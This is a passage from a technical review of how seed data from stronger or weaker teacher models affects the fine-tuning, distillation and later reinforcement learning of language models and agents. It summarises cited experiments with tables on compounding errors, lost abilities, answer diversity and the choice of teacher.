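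For example, suppose a model has to track whether a switch is on or off through a long list of flips. One wrong update makes every later state wrong, until a second mistake happens to cancel the first. After $t$ updates, the recorded state is wrong with probability $\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\right)/2$. Adding this up over all $T$ steps gives the expected number of wrong outputs, which matches a formula that Ross and colleagues give for a problem of this kind:

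$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, it gives the following results.

| Steps | Expected errors with the correct history supplied | Expected errors when the model works alone | Upper bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the errors by almost 90 when the model continues from its own earlier steps, but only by 10 when it is given the correct history.

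This is a worst case, and later theory is more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed the type of loss that SFT uses. It assumed that the same parameters serve every step, as in a language model, and that the teacher always does the same thing in the same state. The upper bound on the student's shortfall then grows only linearly with length. If the total reward has a fixed range, as with a single mark for the final answer, the bound need not grow at all.

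However, Foster and colleagues' main results also assume that the student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly, which is doubtful for a small model copying a much larger one. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, and for random teachers they found that quadratic growth can still occur when every step counts toward the result.

Luo and colleagues tested for compounding errors using 400 arithmetic expressions of 5 to 15 operations, which require no outside knowledge. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 8,000 traces, its accuracy fell by 30% and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Models trained on this little data often restated the same equations and repeated their earlier mistakes. These results fit the theory that errors compound, but the models may also have become worse at each individual step, and the test doesn't distinguish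 between the two explanations.

Lauffer and colleagues measured the mismatch more directly. They compared agents already trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude itself on ten problems, with 50 attempts per model. At each turn, they converted the full history into a numerical representation and measured the distance between the agents' and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Different samples of Claude's own work stayed close together.

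They also tried to fill the gap in the training data. The student began each task, the teacher took over at a random turn, and they trained the student only on the teacher's part. A 32B student trained on 961 of these trajectories and 961 ordinary ones solved 23 more of 500 test problems than one trained on 2,000 ordinary ones. The difference is modest for a test of this size, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

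### Losing other abilities

A model uses the same parameters for every task, but the SFT loss is computed only on the seed data. An update that improves the model's X-ray reports can therefore make it worse at following instructions without raising the loss.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, found this damage after very little fine-tuning. Their original model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text. They gave it a "cold start", another name for the seed step, and then trained it with a variant of GRPO. The cold start lasted either a tenth of an epoch or a full epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMMU, a broad test of reasoning about images, and IFEval, a test of instruction following.

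| Cold start before RL | X-ray reports: MMMU | X-ray reports: IFEval | Image captions: MMMU | Image captions: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 61.9 | 51.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.1 epoch | 47.4 | 57.9 | 48.1 | 52.7 |
| 1 epoch | 43.1 | 55.1 | 45.2 | 30.1 |

The original model scored 51.2% on MMMU and 62.1% on IFEval. For the X-ray task, a tenth of an epoch is about 540 images, fewer than the 1,000 examples in Zhong and colleagues' seed sets.

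All of these scores were measured after RL, so they don't fully isolate the effect of the cold start. But RL alone left general ability almost unchanged, and fine-tuning on captions without RL gave lower scores of 42.4% and 20.7%. Fine-tuning is therefore the likely cause of the damage, which RL after the cold start did not undo.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at only one kind of problem. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-2B to click on the right part of a computer screen, using images from a browser-based copy of Windows 11. Over 1,000 steps of SFT, accuracy on new images of the same kind rose from 70.0% to 82.1%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses real screenshots of professional software, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 47.1%. Scores on two other tests with real screenshots improved slightly. At the best checkpoint, the average of the three tests with real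 screenshots was 60.8%, against 60.9% for the original model, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss.

Even successful distillation can make a model worse at some tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that their 32B student kept most of its general abilities, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, improved. But training on 7,000 QwQ traces reduced its accuracy on grade-school mathematics in several languages from 42.3% to 30.1%.

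### Narrowing the range of answers

At each position in a response, the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. *Token entropy* measures how widely it spreads it. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}p(v)\log p(v)$$

Researchers usually average entropy over all the tokens in a response. If a model can start a solution only with algebra or with a diagram, and is equally likely to choose either, the entropy at that point is 0.69. If it chooses algebra 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06.

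SFT on one answer per problem tends to lower entropy. Suppose the demonstration uses algebra. The loss at that point is $-\log p(\text{algebra})$, which is lowest when algebra has probability 1, even if a diagram would have worked just as well. The model computes each probability from a raw score $z_v$, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-\mathbb{1}[v=y]$$

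where $y$ is the demonstrated token and the last term is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Each alternative is pushed down in proportion to its current probability, so the most plausible alternatives are pushed down hardest. If the seed set had two solutions to the problem, one of each kind, the loss would be lowest at a 50–50 split and the variety would survive.

In practice, a short seed step stops well before it reaches this minimum. But *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) tested nine models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that their outputs became less varied after SFT. The paper attributes this to two effects: the model gives too little weight to rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it loses some of the variety it learned in pretraining.

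Changing which tokens the model imitates can preserve more of this breadth. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a version of SFT that skips tokens where the model is very uncertain and has drifted far from its starting point. Qwen3-4B trained this way reached a pass@32 of 75.8%, compared with 70.2% with ordinary SFT.

Entropy doesn't always fall, though. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one of its own correct answers per problem, the shortest of eight attempts. Token entropy rose slightly in all three runs. One reason may be that the text was already typical of the model. Training on random samples of a model's own writing gives it no push in any direction on average, because

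$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right]=0$$

Any change in the model must come from how the answers were selected, which here favoured short, correct ones. The argument that supervised fine-tuning lowers entropy is therefore strongest when the text comes from another source, or when training makes many passes over the same fixed answers.

The model's entropy rose, but its accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points on GSM8K and by about 3 points on the hardest MATH500 problems. Some of the extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

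### How to detect each kind of damage

All of these measurements require a comparison with the original model, and each kind of damage calls for a different one.

| Damage | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | Checks on individual reasoning steps, including in responses with correct answers, and counts of repeated actions |
| Style without skill | Accuracy on new questions with known answers, instead of human ratings |
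| Compounding errors | Accuracy by length of task, and error rates when the model continues its own text compared with the teacher's |
| Lost abilities | Separate scores on tasks that are absent from the seed data |
| Narrower range | Token entropy, pass@k and the number of distinct correct solutions |

Accuracy on the seeded task can't reveal the loss of an ability that the task doesn't use. It can also fail to reveal that the model's range of answers has narrowed, because a model that concentrates on its most likely answer will often score higher.

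Suppose a model solves one problem on 60% of its tries and another on 30%, because its most common answer to the second is wrong. Fine-tuning makes its most common answers even more common, and the two rates become 95% and 2%. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 48.5%, but average pass@10 falls from 99% to 59%, because ten attempts at the second problem used to include about three correct answers and now usually include none.

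Pass@k depends only on how often the model is correct. As Rath and colleagues point out, it therefore stays the same if a model that used to solve a problem in five ways now solves it equally often in one. Detecting that change requires comparing the correct solutions with one another.

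## Seed data from stronger models

A stronger teacher can supply correct solutions that the student would almost never sample during self-training, so training on them can widen the set of problems on which later training makes progress. However, the strongest teacher is often not the best one for a particular student. In one recent experiment, training three smaller agents to imitate a more successful shopping agent cut their success rates by 38% to 61%.

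### Solutions the student would not find

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the student chooses correctly at each step half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for filtered self-training or RL to use. SFT doesn't depend on these rare successes because the teacher's trace supplies the right choice at every step. If training on such traces raises the student's chance to 80% per step, it will solve the problem in about 1.2% of attempts. Given 64 attempts, it will succeed at least once about half the time, which is enough for self-improvement to begin.

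*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares RL on the agent model Qwen3-8B with and without a seed step, which used 10,000 traces from the larger model GLM-4.7. The table gives average success rates (%) on three tests of software and command-line work.

| Model at the start of RL | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 2.7 | 3.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B seeded by GLM-4.7 | 15.1 | 21.7 | +6.6 |

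The seed raised both the starting point and the later gain, but the 6.6-point gain came from the best of the eight sets of RL tasks that Raoof and colleagues tried. With the other seven, the seeded model finished between 14.1% and 17.4%, so most of those runs hardly changed its score.

RL can sometimes work without seed data from a teacher. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained the same original model to search the web and write long reports with citations. RL alone improved it a great deal, but it still ended below a model that had first trained on just 5% of their seed data, or about 800 GPT-5 trajectories. RL alone probably worked because a judge model scored each report against a list of criteria and gave partial credit, so scores would differ even within a group of poor reports.

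Training on the full seed set of 16,000 trajectories raised the student's average score on four tests from 31.9 to 53.9, and RL then raised it to 65.6. The teacher, GPT-5, scored 51.3 with the same search tools, so the student outscored it even before RL.

A small seed set may add much less. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on verified trajectories from 1,000 tasks, generated by a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 8.6% to 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and from 12.7% to 16.4% on a web research test.

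### Distillation compared with direct RL

The best-known comparison between training on a teacher's traces and RL alone comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) describes training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. One went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems. The other had only SFT, on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

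| Test | RL alone (%) | Distillation alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL model on every test, and on AIME the gap was almost eight of the 30 questions. Taking the RL model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME question raised its score only to 60.0%, still well below the distilled model's score with a single attempt. Inconsistent answers therefore explain only part of the gap.

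This comparison doesn't measure how much a small seed set helps, because the SFT data was hundreds of times larger than the seed sets in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The DeepSeek team also did not follow distillation with RL, though they expected that to help substantially. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason largely through its own RL. SFT then trained a smaller model on solutions that it had not found itself.

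Below 32 billion parameters, RL alone was less reliable. In the team's early runs, a 7B and a 16B model did not improve meaningfully on AIME and grew repetitive as their responses got longer. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of RL, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its training in mathematics may have helped it produce enough correct attempts to learn from. All of these runs used RL methods from 2025 or earlier, and better methods might narrow the gap.

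### When a weaker teacher works better

The idea that a better model can be a worse teacher predates language models. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recounts that in image classification, stopping a teacher's training early could improve the student. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) reported that within a family of language models, responses from larger models did not reliably make better training data than responses from smaller ones. The paper called this the Larger Models' Paradox and explained it by how compatible the responses were with the student.

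In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student's size matters. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher, both from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

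| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
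| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short traces were better for every student up to 3B, and long traces were better for every larger one. The 3B teacher was better only for the three smallest students. Several of these differences are tiny. Two of the five tests have only 70 questions in total, and a single AIME question moves the five-test average by two-thirds of a point. The consistent trend with size is therefore more convincing than any single result. As with the four medical seeds, a seed that does worse than another hasn't necessarily harmed the model.

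Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7B student can also do better with a weaker teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared three teachers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 31,600 examples per training run. When the training examples were mathematics problems, the student averaged 44.2% across eight tests of mathematics, code and science with traces from QwQ-32B, and 41.6% with traces from DeepSeek-R1. When they were code problems, the averages were 44.2% and 42.3%. The standard errors were about half a point, so both differences look real. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model, ahead of QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance exam questions.

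The ranking of the two teachers can reverse in another subject. Zhong and colleagues' 7B student did clearly better on medical questions after training on all of DeepSeek-R1's correct traces.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, pairing eleven teachers with five students that had only been pretrained. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and each student trained separately on every set of solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for eight of the teachers and three of the students.

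| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
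| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |

The teacher's own score poorly predicted the student's final score. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the teacher's parameter count, the average correlation was 0.01. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small on the tests but was the worse teacher for all five students.

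In experiments by Yang, Lai and colleagues, the teacher Qwen3-4B-Thinking came within one point of the best result for every student, including the 14B one. These results don't support their suggestion that a weak teacher such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking can be ineffective for a strong student. Although this teacher was small, it was a capable reasoning model, as were the other ten. Teacher ability would presumably matter more if the range were wider.

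With agents, too, the strongest teacher does not always produce the best student. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on 10,000 trajectories from each of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest teacher on the tests, but its student averaged only 11.9%, while the other four students averaged between 16.5% and 18.6%. One possible reason is that OpenAI does not release its models' full reasoning, so GPT-5.3-Codex's trajectories may have included less of it.

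Other studies find that better teachers produce better students. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two teacher models of the same size wrote article summaries to train students with under a billion parameters. The teachers' own summaries scored 88.6 and 68.8 on a checklist, and their students' scored 75.1 and 56.9, so the 19.8-point gap between the teachers shrank only to 18.2 points between the students. The weaker teacher's student did no better than the original model.

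*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) argues that an overly strong teacher does harm the student, but that the benefits often outweigh the harm. One major benefit is that a stronger teacher solves more problems, so more traces remain after filtering. Experiments that use the same number of examples from every teacher don't measure this benefit.

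### What might cause the mismatch

The evidence that length itself makes long traces harmful is weak. Li, Yue and colleagues took their long and short traces from different models, so the traces differed in style as well as length. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested length more directly by picking the longest of 33 traces for each problem. Compared with a random choice, this raised the Llama-3.1-8B student's score by 5.2 points and lowered the Qwen3-4B student's by 2.6. The smallest student, Qwen2.5-3B, lost only 0.8 points, although it should have lost the most if length were the problem.

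A teacher's brevity can also harm the student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two 8B teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason concisely. The concise teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 59.0% to 56.9%, perhaps because it favoured skipping steps that the student needed.

Unfamiliar wording is a better-supported explanation for why some teachers' traces help less. Yang, Lai and colleagues measured each trace's average *surprisal*, the mean of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the student gives each token before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces by Qwen3-8B averaged 0.65, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 52%, and traces by GPT-OSS-20B averaged 1.36, or about 26%. The student scored 52.0% after training on the Qwen3-8B traces and 42.7% after training on the GPT-OSS-20B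 traces. But text that the student already finds likely gives it less to learn. Magistral-Small's traces were the most familiar, with an average surprisal of 0.55, and the student scored 47.6% with them.

Much of what a model learns from SFT may also be wording. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens whose rank changed most after training on long traces or a large teacher's traces were mainly words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

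A student may also lack the knowledge to follow the teacher, and Gudibande and colleagues warned that it may then learn to guess. Li, Yue and colleagues found that long traces disadvantaged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, much less than the general 1.5B model. This is consistent with a lack of knowledge being the problem, but the extra training would also have made mathematical writing more familiar to the model.

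*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test that could help distinguish a missing skill from difficulty with the teacher's unusual wording. The test gives the student part of a correct trace and measures how often the student can finish the solution. A student that fails even when little remains is probably missing a skill, while one that succeeds can evidently use the teacher's intermediate steps despite their wording.

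Finally, a teacher's habits may depend on abilities that the student doesn't have. A strong model can explore several approaches and still finish because it recognises the right one. A weaker model that copies the exploration without this ability may never finish, which could explain why Luo and colleagues' small models got worse. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that a 0.6B student got a more useful training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from outside teachers, which became competitive for a 1.7B student.

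These causes tend to occur together because a much stronger teacher usually writes longer, less familiar traces that draw on more knowledge. No experiment described here varies one cause while holding the other three fixed.

### Cloning a stronger shopping agent

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of copied habits. The expert was Gemma 4 31B, and the students were Gemma 4 E2B, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent has 30 actions to find and buy a product that meets every requirement in a request. In a second test, from τ²-Bench, the agent serves airline and retail customers while following a written policy.

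The expert beat all three students on both tests, with success rates of 53.1% on WebShop and 65.1% on the airline and retail tasks. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on the expert's trajectories, a method known as *behaviour cloning*, and compared this with two kinds of feedback on the students' own attempts.

| Task and student | Original model | Cloned from expert | Corrected actions | Critiques and corrections |
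|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 58.9 |
| Airline and retail, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| Airline and retail, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Airline and retail, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 60.3 |

Cloning made every student worse on WebShop and better on the airline and retail tasks. Zeng and colleagues inspected the WebShop failures and found that, after cloning, the students kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. They suggest that the students had learned to explore like the expert but hadn't learned when to stop.

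A small change in an agent's tendency to stop could have a large effect. If an agent has found a suitable product and buys it with probability 5% on each turn, there is a 36% chance that it still won't have bought it after 20 more turns. At 1% per turn, the chance rises to 82%. Each successful shopping trip contains only one purchase, so the demonstrations contain far more examples of continuing than of stopping. This explanation is untested.

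The feedback methods began with the student's own attempts. The expert reviewed every step and, for each mistake, wrote a short explanation and the action the student should have taken. For the "corrected actions" column, Zeng and colleagues removed the mistake and trained the student to take the right action in that situation. For the last column, they left the mistake in place, added a message flagging it, and trained the student to write the explanation followed by the right action. They also trained on the student's correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. The finished agents worked without a critic.

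Both methods avoid the covariate shift that Ross and colleagues analysed, because the student learns what to do in situations it reaches itself. On WebShop, cloning hurt performance, but training on corrected actions alone improved it. Training on explanations alone beat training on corrected actions alone by an average of 5 points across all eight combinations of task and student, including runs in which the 31B model learned from critiques of its own attempts.

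However, when writing the critiques, the expert had privileged information that the cloned trajectories did not benefit from, such as the target product on WebShop and the reference actions on the airline and retail tasks. This helps explain how three small students beat the expert's WebShop score. When the expert wrote critiques without this information, the three students' results on the airline and retail tasks fell to 34.2%, 44.7% and 57.7%. At those scores, both Gemma students would have done better with cloning. Zeng and colleagues did not repeat this check on WebShop.

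They also tested how the seed affects later RL, which most of the teacher comparisons above leave out. They ran 300 steps of GRPO on the airline and retail tasks from three versions of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B: the original, the clone, and the one trained on critiques. The clone started RL 5.5 points ahead of the original and earned more reward in training, but it finished no better on held-out tasks. The model trained on critiques finished about 5 points above both and took about 60 steps to match the best held-out result of the run from the original model.

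Zeng and colleagues think cloning taught the student patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then reinforced because it used the same tasks. The 5-point lead is fairly weak evidence because it comes from one student in one setting with 60 held-out tasks. The critique seed's own lead over the original model also seems to have shrunk during RL, from 12.5 points to about 5, so the seed raised scores before and after RL but apparently didn't increase the gain from RL.

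### Fitting the teacher to the student

A mid-sized teacher can reduce the mismatch. According to *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), a 2025 study found that the best teacher size grew roughly in proportion to the student's size. Choosing a teacher this way may be a reasonable starting point within one model family, but Yang, Lai and colleagues' results show that parameter count is a poor guide to teachers from different families.

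Testing a teacher is safer than choosing one by a rule about size. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* recommends first checking that distillation improves on the original model and, if it does, preferring the better teacher when the candidates differ substantially. The first check can reveal when distillation harms the student. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), traces from a 14B teacher raised an 8B student's score on one chemistry measure by 6.5 points but lowered its scores on two others by 3.9 and 5.0 points.

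Mixing easy and difficult traces also seems to help small students. Li, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one long trace for every four short ones. Its average score was 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone and 40.3% for long traces alone. Mixing the 72B and 3B teachers' traces in the same proportion gave 45.8%, about 6 points more than either teacher alone. Llama-3.2-3B gained about 2 points from each mixture. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the one-in-five mixture was the best of the proportions they tried, judged on the same average score.

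Expert trajectories can also be mixed with critiques. For the two Gemma students, Zeng and colleagues' half-and-half mixture outperformed either type of data alone on the airline and retail tasks, reaching 53.7% and 60.1%. Nemotron did better with critiques alone.

Developers can also let the student's own probabilities decide which traces to keep. Choosing the traces with the lowest surprisal is the simplest version, but it favours text with little to teach. Yang, Lai and colleagues therefore combine surprisal with rank, the token's position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least likely. For a trace with tokens $t_k$ at ranks $r_k$, their *rank-surprisal ratio* is

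$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k)}$$

and lower is better. A token with probability 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. If it is the student's second choice, its ratio is 0.43, and if it is the fortieth, its ratio is 8.7. The measure thus favours tokens that the student rarely writes but already ranks near the top.

Yang, Lai and colleagues chose one of the 33 available traces for each problem and trained each student on the resulting dataset. The bottom row shows each student's accuracy with its best single teacher, which the researchers could identify only by training the student on traces from each of the eleven teachers separately. Figures are average accuracy in percent.

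| Choice of traces | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Lowest surprisal | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| Best single teacher | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 34.2 |

The ratio also worked for choosing a teacher when computed from only 200 sample traces per candidate, so a developer wouldn't need to generate a full set from each one. Its rank correlation with the student's final score averaged 0.86 with ranks capped at 100, but fell to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics. They measured the students immediately after SFT, so it is unknown whether traces chosen this way also lead to larger gains from RL.

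The best seed data may change as the student improves. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) found that higher-quality traces were generally better, but that the most suitable difficulty depended on the student's ability. Its method therefore keeps a fixed core of examples and replaces the rest during training.

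## Seed data from weaker models

A weak teacher can improve a stronger student, though often by less than a better teacher would. This explains much of the apparent conflict in published results. In Zhong and colleagues' medical experiment, a student seeded by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.5 points lower than a copy seeded by DeepSeek-R1. But in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), traces from another 1.5B model raised a 7B student's MATH500 score from 60.2% to 79.0%, while RL directly on the student raised it to 80.2%.

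The 6.5 points are the difference between two seeds, while the 18.8 points are a change from the original model. In Yuan and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-14B started at 62.2% and reached 76.0% with correct traces from the 1.5B teacher and 80.8% with correct traces from a 7B teacher. The weaker teacher's traces therefore added 13.8 points, but comparing only the two seeds could make it look as if they had lowered the model's score by 4.8.

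The two experiments also differ in other ways that probably matter.

| Condition | Medical experiment | Mathematics experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher's own training | SFT on about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces | RL on mathematics problems |
| Student | 3B model, already instruction-tuned | 7B to 32B models, not instruction-tuned |
| Questions | Four options | Open answers |
| Chance that a blind guess passes the check | 25% | Close to zero |
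| Original model's score | Not reported | Reported |

### Traces from weak reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models already trained to reason with GRPO as teachers. Each teacher generated one reasoning trace per problem. The students trained on all the traces, only those with correct answers, or only those with wrong answers, for five or ten passes (the paper gives both figures).

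"Weak" sometimes refers only to the teacher's size. The 7B teacher scored 77.8% on MATH500, above the 14B student's original 62.2%. The experiments with 0.5B and 1.5B teachers are better tests of whether a less accurate model can help.

To compare the results with RL, Yuan and colleagues define the *reasoning gap recovered*:

$$\text{RGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on weak traces}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained with RL}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

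For the 7B student and the 1.5B teacher, this is (79.0 − 59.0)/(80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. This 94% is the paper's headline result, and it applies to one teacher, one student and one test.

The formula measures progress from the teacher's score, so its result can be positive even when training makes the student worse. The last column below instead measures progress from the student's original score of 60.2%. All figures are for the 7B student on MATH500.

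| Teacher and its own score | Traces used | Student's score (%) | Gap recovered | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, 32.2% | All | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B, 32.2% | Correct answers only | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5B, 59.0% | All | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B, 59.0% | Correct answers only | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |

With all of the 0.5B teacher's traces, the student lost 8.2 points, yet the formula credits it with recovering 41% of the gap.

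A teacher's tendency to write out its reasoning mattered more than its size. The 7B student reached 71.2% with unfiltered traces from the 1.5B teacher, compared with 67.2% with output from a 32B model without RL training. Among RL-trained teachers, increasing the teacher's size from 1.5B to 7B raised the 32B student's MATH500 score by 11.4%, but increasing it further to 32B added only another 0.4%.

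The 7B student scored even higher when trained on the weak traces than on LIMO, a set of high-quality traces that took it to 70.4%. However, LIMO contains different problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher.

Fine-tuning the 7B student on the filtered traces took about a twenty-fifth as long as GRPO. But the teacher had already been trained with RL, so the method moves some of the training to a smaller model. Yuan and colleagues also stopped after SFT, so their results show the student's starting accuracy but not how much it would gain from later self-improvement.

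### Eliciting and copying

Seed data from a weaker model can elicit an ability that the student already has by showing it what kind of response to write. The student can also copy the weaker model's reasoning, including its errors, and both can happen in the same training run.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of eliciting. The problem is a counting question that reduces to finding the last digit of $2^{10}+3^{10}+\dots+11^{10}$. The weak teacher found the right sum but wrote that $5^{10}$ ends in 0. It ends in 5, so the teacher's final answer was 0 instead of 5. Before training, the student wrote a much shorter solution and got the problem wrong. After training on this teacher's traces, it wrote a solution structured like the teacher's and did the arithmetic correctly.

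The 7B student's GPQA Diamond scores also suggest that eliciting existing abilities was important. It originally scored 14.1% on these four-option science questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. After training on the 1.5B teacher's correct mathematics traces, which probably taught it little science, it scored 33.3%.

*Allspark* (2026) tests whether a small teacher can draw out a larger student's abilities when only the teacher is trained, using RL. The two models take turns continuing the same line of reasoning, and the student writes the final answer. The student still became more accurate in several settings. Because its parameters were fixed, this can't be the result of training it to copy the teacher's skills or errors. The teacher may have steered the student towards abilities it already had, or supplied useful steps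 in the text.

A student can also end up solving problems that its teacher can't. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains software agents with guidance from a teacher. In a test on 688 tasks, a student with the weak teacher Qwen3.5-9B solved 25 that both original models had missed. Some of these may be luck, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. With a stronger teacher, for example, the student solved 65 new tasks at a later checkpoint but failed 44 that it had solved earlier.

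### Weak-to-strong generalization

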